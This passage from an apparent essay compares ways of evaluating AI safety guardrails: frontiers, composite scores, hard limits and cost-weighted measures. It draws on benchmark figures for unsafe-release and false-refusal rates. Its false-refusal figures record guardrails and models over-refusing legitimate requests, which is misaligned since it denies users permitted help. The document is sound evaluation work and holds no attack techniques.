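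Defenders can reply that a frontier only removes systems that nobody should buy, and that a place on it isn't a recommendation. A buyer who sees zero right answers in A's row won't choose it.

This reply is fair for a table of five systems, but in a longer table somebody has to separate the usable systems from the merely undominated ones. Waibl and colleagues use a "deployable frontier" for this, which excludes Lakera Guard on jailbreaks. They define the frontier in words, without a numerical cut-off, so another evaluator could judge differently.

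A composite score can rule out A automatically. HiveTrace, which publishes a guardrail leaderboard, plots false alarms against misses and then combines them into one score. For each dataset, the score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content caught and the share of safe content passed, so it is low if either share is low. A would score 0, B 0.965 and C 0.954. This puts B ahead of C, but a buyer who receives very few harmful requests might reasonably prefer C.

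### More axes, fewer eliminations

A system can stay on the frontier by doing well enough on any one axis or on an unusual combination of axes, so each added axis lets more systems stay on it. *On the Average Number of Maxima in a set of Vectors* (Bentley, Kung and colleagues, 1978) derives a recurrence for the average number of systems on the frontier when the axes are independent and no two systems tie.

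The recurrence can be reconstructed as follows. Let $A(n,d)$ be the average number of undominated systems among $n$ systems on $d$ axes. Take the system that is worst on the first axis. It can't dominate any other system, so the remaining $n-1$ systems contribute $A(n-1,d)$ on average. It is itself undominated only if no other system beats it on all of the remaining $d-1$ axes. Every system is equally likely to pass that test, so the probability is $A(n,d-1)/n$. Adding the two parts gives

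$$A(n,d) = A(n-1,d) + \frac{A(n,d-1)}{n}, \qquad A(n,1) = 1, \quad A(0,d) = 0.$$

| Independent axes | Average number undominated among 33 systems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 25.0 |

For very large $n$, the recurrence gives approximately $(\ln n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$. This approximation is too low for benchmarks of ordinary size. For 33 systems on four axes, it gives about 7, less than half the exact value.

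Real axes aren't independent. If systems that catch more harm also raise more false alarms, fewer systems are dominated. Of the 19 systems with jailbreak results in BELLS-O, six are undominated on detection and false positives, and 17 are undominated when all four axes are counted. If the axes were independent, the expected numbers would be about 3.5 and 10.7. The two systems dominated on all four axes are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which are both worse than GPT-5.4 on every axis.

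On harmful requests, by contrast, Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest detection rate of 24 systems and no false alarms, so it is alone on the two-axis frontier.

One reply is to drop axes that repeat each other. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guardrails for AI systems that control a body such as a robot's, found that the share of safe tasks an agent completed closely followed the guardrail's false-positive rate. Giving one guardrail a camera image as well as text lowered its false-positive rate from 26.76% to 18.12% and raised task completion from 45.15% to 50.67%. A benchmark could report only one of these two measures and lose little information.

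It would still need to include latency. The slowest guardrail in that study made the agent take about 20 times as long, while one version of Llama Guard made it slightly faster than having no guardrail (a ratio of 0.91). That version checks the agent's plan, and Llama Guard wrongly flagged 18.39% of safe tasks at that stage. Blocked tasks probably end early, so a reader who saw only the latency figures might think the guardrail was efficient when it was blocking safe tasks.

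I think a long frontier is sometimes the correct result. If 17 systems each offer something that the others don't, any shorter list must depend on someone's priorities. A reader with a two-second limit and no budget for API calls can quickly narrow the list, and readers with other constraints will narrow it differently.

Most readers would still like a ranking, and the BELLS-O website provides one. According to the project page, Waibl and colleagues rank systems on their live leaderboard by combining the four axes with equal weights, which users can change. This is a sensible compromise, but readers who keep the default weights get the kind of composite that the paper argues against.

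### Small differences that decide membership

An evaluator who removes dominated systems treats any difference as real, however small. For example, gpt-oss-20b stays on the four-axis jailbreak frontier even though Ministral 14B detects slightly more jailbreaks and answers in 0.52 seconds, compared with 2.39 for gpt-oss-20b. It stays because its false-positive rate is about half a percentage point lower, well within the uncertainty, and because it costs 0.6 cents less per 1,000 prompts. gpt-oss-20b also gave no usable verdict on a quarter of all jailbreak and injection prompts, which none of the four axes measures.

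Scoring rules can affect results as much as noise can. Anthropic's safety filter stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from answering some harmless prompts, and BELLS-O counts each stop as a verdict of "harmful". Excluding these cases would lower the model's false-positive rate on jailbreak prompts from 14.4% to 3.5%. That would be the lowest rate of all 19 systems, so GPT-5.4 would no longer dominate Claude Sonnet 4.6.

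Test size is another source of error. A system with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean up to 130 wrongly refused requests among B's 10,000 legitimate ones. Large datasets can also be less informative than their size suggests. One of the jailbreak sets has 8,233 harmful prompts, all variations on ten requests. The authors estimate that it is about as informative as 155 unrelated prompts.

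Vendors also change their systems. Over roughly six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because of an update.

Defenders of the frontier can address most of this without giving it up. They can repeatedly resample the test prompts, rebuild the frontier each time, and report how often each system appears on it. They can also treat differences below a stated size as ties, in which case Ministral 14B would remove gpt-oss-20b from the frontier. Neither remedy helps if the prompts are unrepresentative, but a single headline score has the same problem and usually makes it harder to see. HiveTrace, for example, publishes no intervals or sample sizes, and warns that small differences in its ranking may not be statistically significant.

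Averages within an axis are a harder problem, because a system with worse overall error rates can do better on one category of request. Qwen3Guard 8B dominates Ministral 3B on the two overall error rates for harmful requests, so an evaluator who published only that frontier would leave out Ministral. But on the 100 requests about self-harm, Ministral caught 96.2% and Qwen3Guard 91.0%. GPT-5.2, which caught 89.5% of harmful requests overall, caught only 66.6% of these. With 100 requests, the gap between Ministral and Qwen3Guard could be chance, but a counselling service would want to test both. It can see that Ministral is worth testing only because Waibl and colleagues publish results for each category, including for systems off the frontier.

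## The case for setting limits first and ranking what passes

A buyer choosing among many systems on the frontier usually starts by ruling out those that are unacceptable on one measure, whatever they offer on the others. Some evaluators think a published comparison should work the same way, because certain failures shouldn't be traded for gains elsewhere. A clinic that can tolerate only a few harmful answers has no use for a system that gives more, even if it is cheaper and faster.

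A composite score automatically lets gains on some measures offset losses on others. Suppose an evaluator averages quality, the share of harmful requests stopped, and the share of legitimate requests not refused, with equal weights. C then scores 93.4 and B scores 92.8. C lets through four times as many harmful outputs as B, but scores higher because it has fewer false refusals and more right answers.

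An evaluator who sets limits first declares them before testing, measures every system, discards any system that breaks a limit, and ranks the rest on one measure. If that measure is quality, the rule is

$$\max_{s}\; Q(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(s)\le u,\quad F(s)\le f,\quad L(s)\le \ell,\quad H(s)\le h.$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the quality of system $s$, $U$ its unsafe release rate, $F$ its false refusal rate, $L$ its tail latency and $H$ the human review it needs. The other lowercase letters are the limits. Only systems that meet all four limits are ranked, and they are ranked by quality alone.

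### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the simplest version of this approach in 1933. A statistical test can raise a false alarm or miss a real effect. They proposed fixing the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, then choosing the test that misses the fewest real effects within that limit. For a guardrail, a false alarm is a false refusal and a miss is an unsafe release.

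They also proved which test is best. For each request $x$, the guardrail should compute

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{harmful})}{p(x\mid \text{legitimate})},$$

which is how much more often such a request turns up among harmful requests than among legitimate ones. It should block the request if this ratio is above a threshold, and set the threshold as low as the cap on false refusals allows. In this invented example, a guardrail can tell four kinds of request apart.

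| Kind of request | Harmful (of 100) | Legitimate (of 10,000) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 300 |
| 2 | 25 | 80 | 31 |
| 3 | 10 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 9,500 | 0.05 |

Under a 1% cap, the guardrail can refuse up to 100 legitimate requests. Blocking kind 1 uses 20 of these refusals and stops 60 harmful requests. Blocking kind 2 uses the other 80 and stops 25 more, for a total of 85. If the guardrail used all 100 refusals on kind 3 instead, it would stop only two or three harmful requests. A 5% cap would let it block the first three kinds and stop 95 harmful requests.

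The proof assumes exact values for these ratios, but real guardrails only estimate them. If a guardrail's score puts requests in the wrong order, no threshold will correct that. The original rule also has only one cap, which a filter can always meet by blocking nothing. A buyer with four caps and a handful of finished products may find that no product meets all four.

### Speed tests with an entry standard

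MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, is a well-established example of ranking within limits. Engineers can often make a model run faster by storing its numbers less precisely, but this can make its answers worse. A ranking on speed alone would favor the faster version even if its answers were worse.

The industry consortium that runs the tests, MLCommons (2026), describes the limits for one model, gpt-oss-120b, in version 6.0. An entry must score at least 82.92% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 74.95% on graduate-level science questions and 84.68% on coding tasks. In the server test, queries then arrive at random times. The 99th-percentile wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) may be at most 3 seconds, and later tokens may take at most 80 milliseconds each. An interactive version lowers these limits to 2 seconds and 15 milliseconds.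 The result of a server test, as MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page defines it, is the highest rate of queries that a system can support within its latency limit. (A newer round, which Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* covers, may have changed some of these limits.)

Latency limits can change results substantially. StorageReview reports that a system with 288 NVIDIA chips running DeepSeek-R1 produced about 2.49 million tokens per second in the offline test, which has no latency limit, and 1.56 million, or 38% less, in the server test, which has one. The limit may not explain the whole gap, because queries in the offline test also arrive all at once.

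For gpt-oss-120b, MLCommons measures accuracy on hard problems, including science questions, and speed on summarising medical articles. An entrant could therefore sacrifice quality for speed on the summaries without lowering its accuracy score. To prevent this, MLCommons rechecks accuracy on the science questions with the system in its speed mode. It also requires the average summary length to be within 10% of the reference version's, since an entrant could otherwise gain speed by cutting summaries short.

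Safety evaluators need a similar check. If they measure unsafe releases on one set of prompts and latency on another, a vendor could switch on a slow guardrail only for the first set.

### Filters compared at the same false refusal rate

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used a cap to compare two ways of filtering requests. Jev is a model that gives a probability for a judgement the developer specifies, in this case whether a text is harmful. The researchers placed it in front of a small language model and tested this setup on 970 prompts. Of these, 720 were harmful, including 200 from XSTest, and the other 250 were XSTest's safe prompts.

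The first filter, a single gate, blocked a prompt if Jev put the probability of harm at 0.5 or more. The second, a tiered filter, blocked prompts at 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it let the model answer and then had Jev check the answer. This let through some legitimate questions that the single gate had blocked, such as "What is suicide?"

With these settings, the single gate let the model answer 7.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and left 10.8% of the safe ones unanswered. The tiers let it answer 18.5% of the unsafe prompts and left 4.0% of the safe ones unanswered. Neither filter is better on both measures, so a frontier would include both. Cognetti and Krishnamachari then retuned both filters to a false refusal rate of 4.0%.

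| Filter | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | Requests needing a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers, original settings | 4.0% | 18.5% | 8.1% |
| Single gate, retuned | 4.0% | 14.5% | none |
| Tiers, retuned | 4.0% | 12.5% | 3.0% |

The original tiers were therefore worse than a single gate with a higher threshold, which answered fewer unsafe prompts and never needed a second check. The retuned tiers did better than the gate by only four prompts out of 200, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison.

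They also tuned both filters on 60% of the prompts, with a 10% cap on false refusals, and tested them on the other 40%. On the new prompts, both filters refused 14.0% of the safe ones and answered 2.8% of the harmful ones. The tuned tiers no longer used the second check, so they had become a single gate. The test included only 100 safe prompts, and a filter with a true false-refusal rate of 10% would refuse 14 or more of them about one time in eight. Chance could therefore explain the result, but tuning a filter to sit exactly at the cap leaves no margin for this kind of variation.

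The unsafe release rates are probably lower than these answer rates, because the study counts a prompt as answered if the reply contains none of 14 stock refusal phrases. In a manual check of 40 such replies to harmful prompts, from the model without a filter, six were harmless.

### The five systems under different limits

Suppose a buyer of one of the five invented systems accepts at most five unsafe releases per 100 harmful requests and a false refusal rate of at most 2%. A and B refuse too many legitimate requests, C has too many unsafe releases, and E fails both limits, so only D is left. If the buyer also wants 99% of requests finished within ten seconds, D's 40-minute reviews rule it out too.

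| Limits | Systems that pass | Most right answers |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 unsafe releases and 2% false refusals | D | D |
| The same, with a 99th percentile of at most 10 seconds | none | none |
| The same three, but with false refusals up to 6% | B | B |
| The same three, but with up to 8 unsafe releases | C | C |
| The same three, with both of these changes | B, C, E | C |

The empty row is useful because it shows a buyer that nothing on the market is good enough. A ranking or a frontier can't show this, because a ranking always has a winner and a frontier always has at least one member. Yu and colleagues also allow for this outcome in their survey, where a release policy is infeasible if the available evidence and resources can't satisfy all its limits.

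The buyer can accept more false refusals and choose B, accept more unsafe releases and choose C, or accept the wait and return to D. The buyer began by saying that none of these failures could be traded off against the others, but now has to accept one or buy nothing.

### Where to put the cut-off

Critics object that the choice of cut-off can decide the result. The system in the earlier example from Yu and colleagues has an error rate of 0.5% and a coverage of 60%. It passes if the limits are an error rate of at most 0.6% and a coverage of at least 55%, but fails if the error limit is lowered to 0.2%.

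A system that makes 30 errors in 6,000 answers passes a 0.6% limit, but its true error rate may still be above the limit, since the 95% interval is roughly 0.34% to 0.71%. An evaluator who wanted the whole interval below 0.6% would pass the system only if it made 24 errors or fewer.

Small changes in a system's settings can also determine whether it passes. At a threshold of 0.50, the single gate in the Jev study led to refusals on 27 of the 250 safe prompts, two more than a 10% cap would allow. At 0.51, it led to 25 refusals and would pass. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing each system at the best setting that meets the limits, rather than at its default.

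More limits also mean more chances to fail by accident. An evaluator might cap each of ten categories of harm separately, so that a good average can't hide failures on self-harm. If a good system has an independent 5% chance of breaking each cap through bad luck, it will break at least one about 40% of the time.

Defenders can reply that many limits come from the buyer's circumstances. Callers will wait only a limited time for a voice assistant to answer, and a team of reviewers has a fixed number of hours. An organisation may also have a reliability target for a workflow, as in *READY or Not*. Where circumstances don't set the limits, the evaluator can publish results under several sets of them, as MLCommons does with its server and interactive tests.

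However, this gives vendors some room to choose. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel each emphasised different configurations, models and scenarios in version 6.0, so their results were only partly comparable.

MLCommons has since moved some way towards the frontier approach. On its *Benchmark Suite Results* page, it promises "no more single-point measurements" with its newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which plots each system's speed across a range of loads. It keeps quality targets but lets readers decide how much delay they can accept. NVIDIA (2026) published its results from version 1.0 in November 2026. Safety evaluators could similarly set limits on the failures that no reader would accept and use separate columns for the measures on which readers differ.

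### No credit for beating a limit

In the last row of the table, C ranks above B because it has more right answers. B has two unsafe releases and C has eight, but both are within the limit, so the difference doesn't affect their ranking.

A buyer who cares about this difference can set a lower limit, but a limit also affects what vendors do. A vendor whose system has two unsafe releases under a cap of five can loosen its guardrail until it reaches five if this produces more right answers. The Neyman–Pearson rule is to use the full allowance, and MLPerf gives entrants a similar incentive. For the model Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons sets the accuracy threshold at 99% of what the model achieves with 16-bit numbers. Entrants can therefore give up as much as 1% of that accuracy for speed without hurting their ranking.

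Buyers should therefore expect about as much harm as their limit allows, and set the limit at a level they would be content with. A limit they see as a worst case is probably too high.

Sometimes a system should get no credit for doing better than a limit requires, as when an overnight job finishes an hour before its deadline. But every extra case of harm matters, so the evaluator can use the unsafe release rate to break ties among the systems that pass, or include it in the measure used to rank them.

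### Limits chosen after the results

A vendor who has seen the results can make its own system win, if that system is on the frontier, by setting each limit at the system's own result. Only a system with identical results could also pass, because any other system is worse on at least one axis. The vendor of A, for example, could demand zero unsafe releases, which no other system achieves.

This trick doesn't work for a dominated system. C meets every limit that E meets and gets more answers right, so E can't come first under any limits.

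Evaluators should publish the limits before the test. Yu and colleagues say the limits should reflect how much harm is tolerable and how much service is useful, and that nobody should choose them afterwards to make a policy look successful. The evaluator should also check whether the system meets the limits on prompts the vendor didn't use for tuning, since otherwise the vendor can tune its thresholds to pass on the test prompts.

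Limits set early may be too strict, as in the empty row of the table. The buyer can then loosen one, but should also publish the original limits, state that nothing passed them, and explain the change.

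## The case for pricing each error and adding up the cost

A buyer who sets limits first still implicitly judges how much worse an unsafe release is than a false refusal. In the Neyman–Pearson example, a 1% cap on false refusals led the buyer to block the first two kinds of request but not the third. Blocking the second kind, with 25 harmful requests and 80 legitimate ones, makes sense only if one unsafe release is more than 3.2 times as bad as one false refusal. Allowing the third kind, with 10 harmful requests and 400 legitimate ones, makes sense only if it is less than 40 times as bad. A buyer who prefers a 5% cap is assuming that it is between 40 and 1,900 times as bad.

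The other approaches imply prices too. An evaluator who counts all errors equally gives misses and false alarms the same price, and one who ranks guardrails by recall alone prices a false alarm at zero. Some evaluators conclude that buyers should state their prices, multiply each by the number of errors, and choose the system with the lowest total. The prices will be rough, but other people can see and dispute them.

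### Expected cost per request

The average cost of handling one request is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \pi\,U\,c_U + (1-\pi)\,F\,c_F + r + h\,c_h.$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence of harmful requests, $U$ is the unsafe release rate and $F$ is the false refusal rate. The price of an unsafe release is $c_U$, and the price of a false refusal is $c_F$. Each request costs $r$ to run. People review a share $h$ of requests, and each review costs $c_h$.

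Suppose an unsafe release costs $50 and a false refusal costs $1. C's unsafe releases then cost 4 cents per request, its false refusals 1 cent and its computing 1 cent. D's reviewers cut the cost of unsafe releases to 1 cent but add 3 cents for the reviewing, so both systems cost 6 cents per request. If an unsafe release costs more than $50, D is cheaper.

The table gives the cheapest of the five systems at other prices. It prices wrong answers and waiting time at zero for now.

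| Price of a false refusal | C is cheapest if an unsafe release costs | Next cheapest system, and its range | A is cheapest above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | less than $10 | B, $10 to $419 | $419 |
| $0.50 | less than $37 | B, $37 to $2,319 | $2,319 |
| $1 | less than $50 | D, $50 to $4,755 | $4,755 |
| $5 | less than $50 | D, $50 to $24,555 | $24,555 |

If a false refusal costs 50 cents, D is not the cheapest at any price of an unsafe release. Moving from B to D costs 70 cents for each false refusal avoided, which is more than the 50 cents it saves. E is never the cheapest either, because B dominates it.

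The last column is reasonable even though A refuses everything. If an unsafe release costs $4,755, D's two remaining ones cost about $9,500, which is as much as the buyer would lose by refusing the other 9,900 legitimate requests, after saving on reviewers and computing. In practice, a buyer facing such a high price would look for the few subjects that cause it and refuse only requests on those. A single price for all unsafe releases can't represent this option, so buyers should price different kinds of harm separately.

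These thresholds are only as accurate as the rates used to calculate them. C and D differ by six unsafe releases, but if the true difference were three, the threshold between them would be $100 instead of $50. It would also rise if harmful requests were rarer in real traffic than in the test.

### Prices that the buyer leaves out

Leaving out a cost means pricing it at zero, which can change the result as much as a wrong price can. D makes about 300 users wait 40 minutes. If each of those waits costs $1 and a false refusal also costs $1, D is more expensive than B at every price of an unsafe release. C is then cheapest when an unsafe release costs less than about $70, and B is cheapest above that. A wait has to cost only about 40 cents for D to be more expensive than B at every price of an unsafe release.

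Wrong answers also need a price. B gives 950 of them, while C and D give 990 each. If false refusals cost $1 and waits are again free, B becomes cheaper than D once a wrong answer costs more than about $3. Above about $10, A is the cheapest of the five even if unsafe releases cost nothing, because roughly one in ten of the other systems' answers is wrong.

### Cost curves

Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, note that evaluation is straightforward when the price of each error and the share of each class are fixed and known. When they aren't, an evaluator can plot each system's cost across all possible values. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, show how to do this on one chart for any filter that sorts cases into two classes.

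For a guardrail, the horizontal axis combines prevalence with the two prices:

$$x=\frac{\pi\,c_U}{\pi\,c_U+(1-\pi)\,c_F}.$$

At $x=0$, only false refusals cost anything, either because nobody sends harmful requests or because unsafe releases do no damage. At $x=1$, only unsafe releases do. The vertical axis is the cost of the system's errors as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong, which works out as

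$$y = U\,x + F\,(1-x).$$

Each system is therefore a straight line from its false refusal rate on the left to its unsafe release rate on the right. B's line falls from 5% to 2%, C's rises from 1% to 8%, and they cross at $x=0.4$. With one harmful request for every 100 legitimate ones, the crossing corresponds to an unsafe release being 67 times as bad as a false refusal. C is better to the left of the crossing and B to the right. The lowest line at each point gives the best system there, and these lowest segments form what Drummond and Holte call the lower envelope.

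The chart also includes two trivial systems. One refuses everything, so its line falls from 100% to 0%, and one releases everything, so its line rises from 0% to 100%. A system's operating range is the stretch where it beats both. C does so when an unsafe release is between 1.1 and about 1,240 times as bad as a false refusal. Below that range, a buyer would do better with no filter, and above it, with no service.

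This check catches mistakes that readers can miss in a table of results. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of an earlier study that had compared ways of training a classifier when one error costs 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as much as the other. On a sonar dataset, the classifiers trained by oversampling had an operating range from 0.28 to 0.75, and the cost ratios of 5 and 10 fell outside it. At those ratios, putting every case in the same class would have cost less than using any of the classifiers compared. Drummond and Holte say they use the study only to show how easy this is to overlook, not to single it out.

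Pricing can also rule out systems that are on the frontier. Suppose three guardrails have unsafe release rates of 2%, 6% and 12%, and false refusal rates of 8%, 6% and 0.5%. None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. If cost is $x$ times the unsafe release rate plus $1 - x$ times the false refusal rate, the second guardrail costs less than the first only when $x$ is below $1/3$, and less than the third only when $x$ is above about 0.48, so it is never the cheapest.

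Cost curves in their original form include only the two kinds of error. D's line is never above B's or C's on such a chart, because the cost of D's reviewers is left out. An evaluator comparing systems with different running costs has to add those costs in money, as in the table of break-even prices. Drummond and Holte also assume that every cost is finite, which a buyer worried about a catastrophe may not accept.

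### Net value within hard limits

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, try to combine prices with hard limits. Their measure, risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, is the value a system delivers minus what it costs:

$$\text{RADE} = V - \lambda\Big(C_{\text{infer}}+C_{\text{retry}}+C_{\text{review}}+\sum_k p_k L_k\Big).$$

$V$ is the average value per request from correct completions. The first three costs are for running the model, retrying and human review. $p_k$ is the probability of failure type $k$, and $L_k$ is the damage that failure does. The factor $\lambda$ converts costs into the units of value, and equals 1 if both are in dollars. A refused request adds nothing to $V$, so a false refusal needs its own $p_k L_k$ term only if it does damage beyond that lost value.

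The sum covers only failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. For harms without one, such as a severe clinical error, the buyer sets a maximum probability. Average latency, exposure of private data and computing capacity also have limits. Abbas and colleagues compare net values only among systems that meet all the limits, so a high net value can't make up for breaking one.

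They subtract costs instead of dividing by them because a ratio can favour systems that do very little very cheaply. In their example, each correct completion is worth $1.

| System | Requests completed correctly | Cost per request | Value ÷ cost | Value − cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | $0.01 | 20 | $0.19 |
| Second | 90% | $0.10 | 9 | $0.80 |

The ratio puts the first system ahead, although the second delivers over four times as much net value. The first system would be the better choice only if a completion were worth less than about 13 cents. Cost per right answer has the same fault as the ratio, because it favors the first system at 5 cents over the second at 11 cents. Abbas and colleagues would therefore report cost per right answer only next to the completion rate, or only among systems that complete some minimum share of requests.

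A ratio also depends on what the evaluator counts as zero value. Suppose the operator already has a help page worth 15 cents per request and counts only the improvement over it. The two ratios become 5 and 7.5, which reverses the ranking. Both net values fall by 15 cents, so their order stays the same.

A model that costs more per request can be cheaper overall once retries and reviews are counted. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per request, needs a 5-cent retry on 20% of requests, and sends 5% to a reviewer at $1 each, for an average of 7 cents per request. At the same retry and review prices, a larger model that costs 4 cents per request, retries 5% and sends 1% to a reviewer averages about 5.3 cents.

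If a buyer allows at most five unsafe releases per 100 harmful requests, three of the five systems remain: A, B and D. If the buyer also values a right answer at $1, D has the highest net value of the three over all 10,100 requests, at $8,509, compared with $8,429 for B and a loss of $10 for A. C's net value would be higher, at $8,809, but C exceeds the cap. If a right answer were worth less than about 78 cents, B would have a higher net value than D.

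This combination keeps some of the weaknesses of hard limits. If the buyer treats all unsafe releases as impossible to price, a system again gets no credit for having fewer of them than the cap allows. Because the latency limit is on the average, a system could make a very small share of its users wait 40 minutes and still pass.

Abbas and colleagues did not test any systems with the RADE framework, but they propose a minimum list of what to report about any deployed system.

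| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Task utility | Success on requests like those the system will receive |
| Selective reliability | Error rate at each level of coverage, share of requests not answered, and whether stated confidence matches accuracy |
| Failure severity | Number of errors in each class of severity |
| Resource cost | Tokens, computing, memory, latency and money |
| Oversight load | Rates of review and retry, who receives escalated cases, and how long they take |
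| Update stability | Changes in previously tested behaviour after each update |
| Memory governance | What the system stores and for how long, whether deletion works, and how much leaks |
| Evidence quality | Accuracy of retrieval, age of sources, and results of checks on the evidence |

The list has no separate entry for false refusals. They would lower task utility and raise the share of unanswered requests, but readers couldn't tell how many of the unanswered requests were legitimate.

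### Composite scores that hide their prices

The formula for a composite score implicitly sets how much each kind of failure counts relative to the others. Small changes to the formula can therefore reverse a ranking even if nobody has changed their mind about how bad each failure is.

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, rank models on safety and capability. They considered a simple average, but thought it would reward a model for improving one score while ignoring the other. They chose a measure of how close a model comes to perfect scores on both:

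$$1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2+(1-y)^2}{2}},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two scores. The table applies three formulas to two invented models.

| Formula | Model with scores of 1.00 and 0.50 | Model with 0.655 on both | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.750 | 0.655 | First |
| Harmonic mean | 0.667 | 0.655 | First |
| Distance to the optimum | 0.646 | 0.655 | Second |

The harmonic mean and the distance measure both penalise imbalance, yet they give conflicting results here. The safety score contains another weighting, because some of the 57 safety datasets test whether a model overreacts to harmless prompts, and the number of these datasets affects how heavily false refusals count.

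*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates guardrails for AI agents using the harmonic mean of the agent's score on benign tasks and 100 minus its harm score. The harm score measures how much of the harmful tasks the agent completes. The benign scores in the table are derived from the published figures.

| Agent | Benign score | Harm score | Harmonic mean | Simple average |
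|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guardrail | 86.4 | 77.0 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with ShieldLM-14B | 13.8 | 0.7 | 24.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no guardrail | 82.4 | 21.7 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.1 with the researchers' own guardrail | 74.1 | 13.7 | 79.7 | 80.2 |

For Qwen3-32B, the harmonic mean ranks the unguarded agent higher, although it completes most of the harmful work. The simple average ranks the guarded one higher, although that agent does hardly any useful work. With stated prices, the disagreement is easier to understand. The guardrail removes 76.3 points of harm and 72.6 points of benign performance, so it is worth having if a point of harm is at least 0.95 times as bad as a point of lost benign performance. For GPT-5.1, the break-even ratio is 1.04. A reader who thinks harm is even slightly worse than lost usefulness would prefer the guarded agent in both cases, which is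 the opposite of the ranking by harmonic mean. (Sun and colleagues' main result is much less close. Over four agents, their guardrail raises the average score from 62.4 to 80.9.)

The exchange rate in a harmonic mean also changes with the system's scores. If $b$ is the benign score and $s$ is 100 minus the harm score, reducing harm by one point raises the result as much as gaining $(b/s)^2$ benign points. That is about 14 benign points for the unguarded Qwen3-32B, but about a fiftieth of a point with ShieldLM. A changing rate makes sense if the aim is to push developers to fix whatever their system does worst, but the harm to a victim is the same in both cases.

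White Circle's *CircleGuardBench Leaderboard* (2025) ranks guardrails by a composite score that includes speed. According to the company's announcement of *CircleGuardBench*, the score multiplies a guardrail's F1 scores and adjusts the product for errors and running time. A perfect guardrail that exceeds the acceptable time limit scores 0.7. White Circle notes that a fast guardrail with 0.95 accuracy can beat a slow one that makes no mistakes.

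Whether a fast guardrail outscores a slow but otherwise perfect one can depend on the number of tests. Suppose the fast guardrail has an F1 score of 0.95 on every test and no penalty for speed or other errors. Over six tests, the product of its scores is 0.735, and it beats the slow one. A seventh test with the same result lowers the product to 0.698, and it loses, even though neither guardrail has changed and nobody has decided that speed matters less.

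### Who pays, and who sets the price

The operator pays for computing and reviewers, while false refusals and delays mostly harm users. Unsafe releases can harm people who have never used the system. An operator that adds up only its own costs may therefore choose a different system from one that counts everyone's.

Suppose each unsafe release causes $400 of damage, of which the operator pays $20 in compensation. An operator that chooses C over D saves $300 on reviewers and pays $120 more in compensation, a net gain of $180. But the six extra unsafe releases cause $2,400 of damage, so even after the $300 saving, everyone together is $2,100 worse off. False refusals can create a similar gap between the operator's costs and the total. If the operator loses less than about 0.9 cents when it turns a legitimate user away, A is its cheapest system even with unsafe releases priced at zero, because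 answering the user costs it more than refusing.

Abbas and colleagues say that the price of a failure should cover the damage to everyone it affects, not just the operator's liability. Payments that only move money between people should count only for the net damage they reflect. By default, they would set a hard limit on any harm that falls on people who never accepted the risk, or whose price would rest on assumption alone. Each limit should also hold for every affected group separately.

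Operators have an interest in low prices for harm and loose limits, so Abbas and colleagues say they shouldn't set them alone. They suggest involving regulators, independent auditors or the communities at risk, depending on the field, and want the operator at least to publish its prices with reasons. Benchmark makers can have similar interests. White Circle released its leaderboard together with two of its own guard models, which it says beat ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics. If so, the choice of formula doesn't affect which models win those comparisons, but it could still matter against a rival that is better on one measure and worse on another.

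After seeing the results, a vendor has less freedom to choose prices than to choose limits. D's vendor, for example, would have to argue that a false refusal costs at least 70 cents and an unsafe release at least $50, and buyers can judge whether those figures are plausible.

### Reporting a range of prices

People who can't agree on one price may still agree on a range. Drummond and Holte describe a method from earlier work by Adams and Hand, in which experts put rough probabilities on the possible conditions and the evaluator calculates each system's average cost. Suppose a false refusal costs $1, and an unsafe release has a 95% chance of costing $10 and a 5% chance of costing $2,000. An unsafe release then costs $109.50 on average. D is cheaper on average, at $720 compared with $1,077 for C, but a buyer who used only the most likely price of $10 would choose C.

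An average can hide how much the result depends on the probabilities, so evaluators should also publish the prices at which the best system changes. Abbas and colleagues similarly recommend reporting results for several values of $\lambda$ when nobody has agreed on one. Suppose everybody accepts that an unsafe release costs between $100 and $1,000, a false refusal costs between 50 cents and $5, and waits and wrong answers are free. A, C and E are then never the cheapest. The buyer should choose D if a false refusal costs more than 70 cents and B if it costs less.

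## Does blocking more harm mean refusing more legitimate requests?

A stricter guardrail usually stops more harmful requests but also refuses more legitimate ones. A guardrail that is better at telling the two apart can reduce both unsafe releases and false refusals. If one system has fewer unsafe releases and another has fewer false refusals, a buyer who has priced each error can choose between them.

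How much readers can learn from a report that gives only the unsafe release rate depends on how developers lowered that rate. If they mostly used better guardrails, a fall in the rate would seldom hide a rise in false refusals, but if they mostly used stricter ones, readers should expect such a rise.

### Stricter guardrails and better ones

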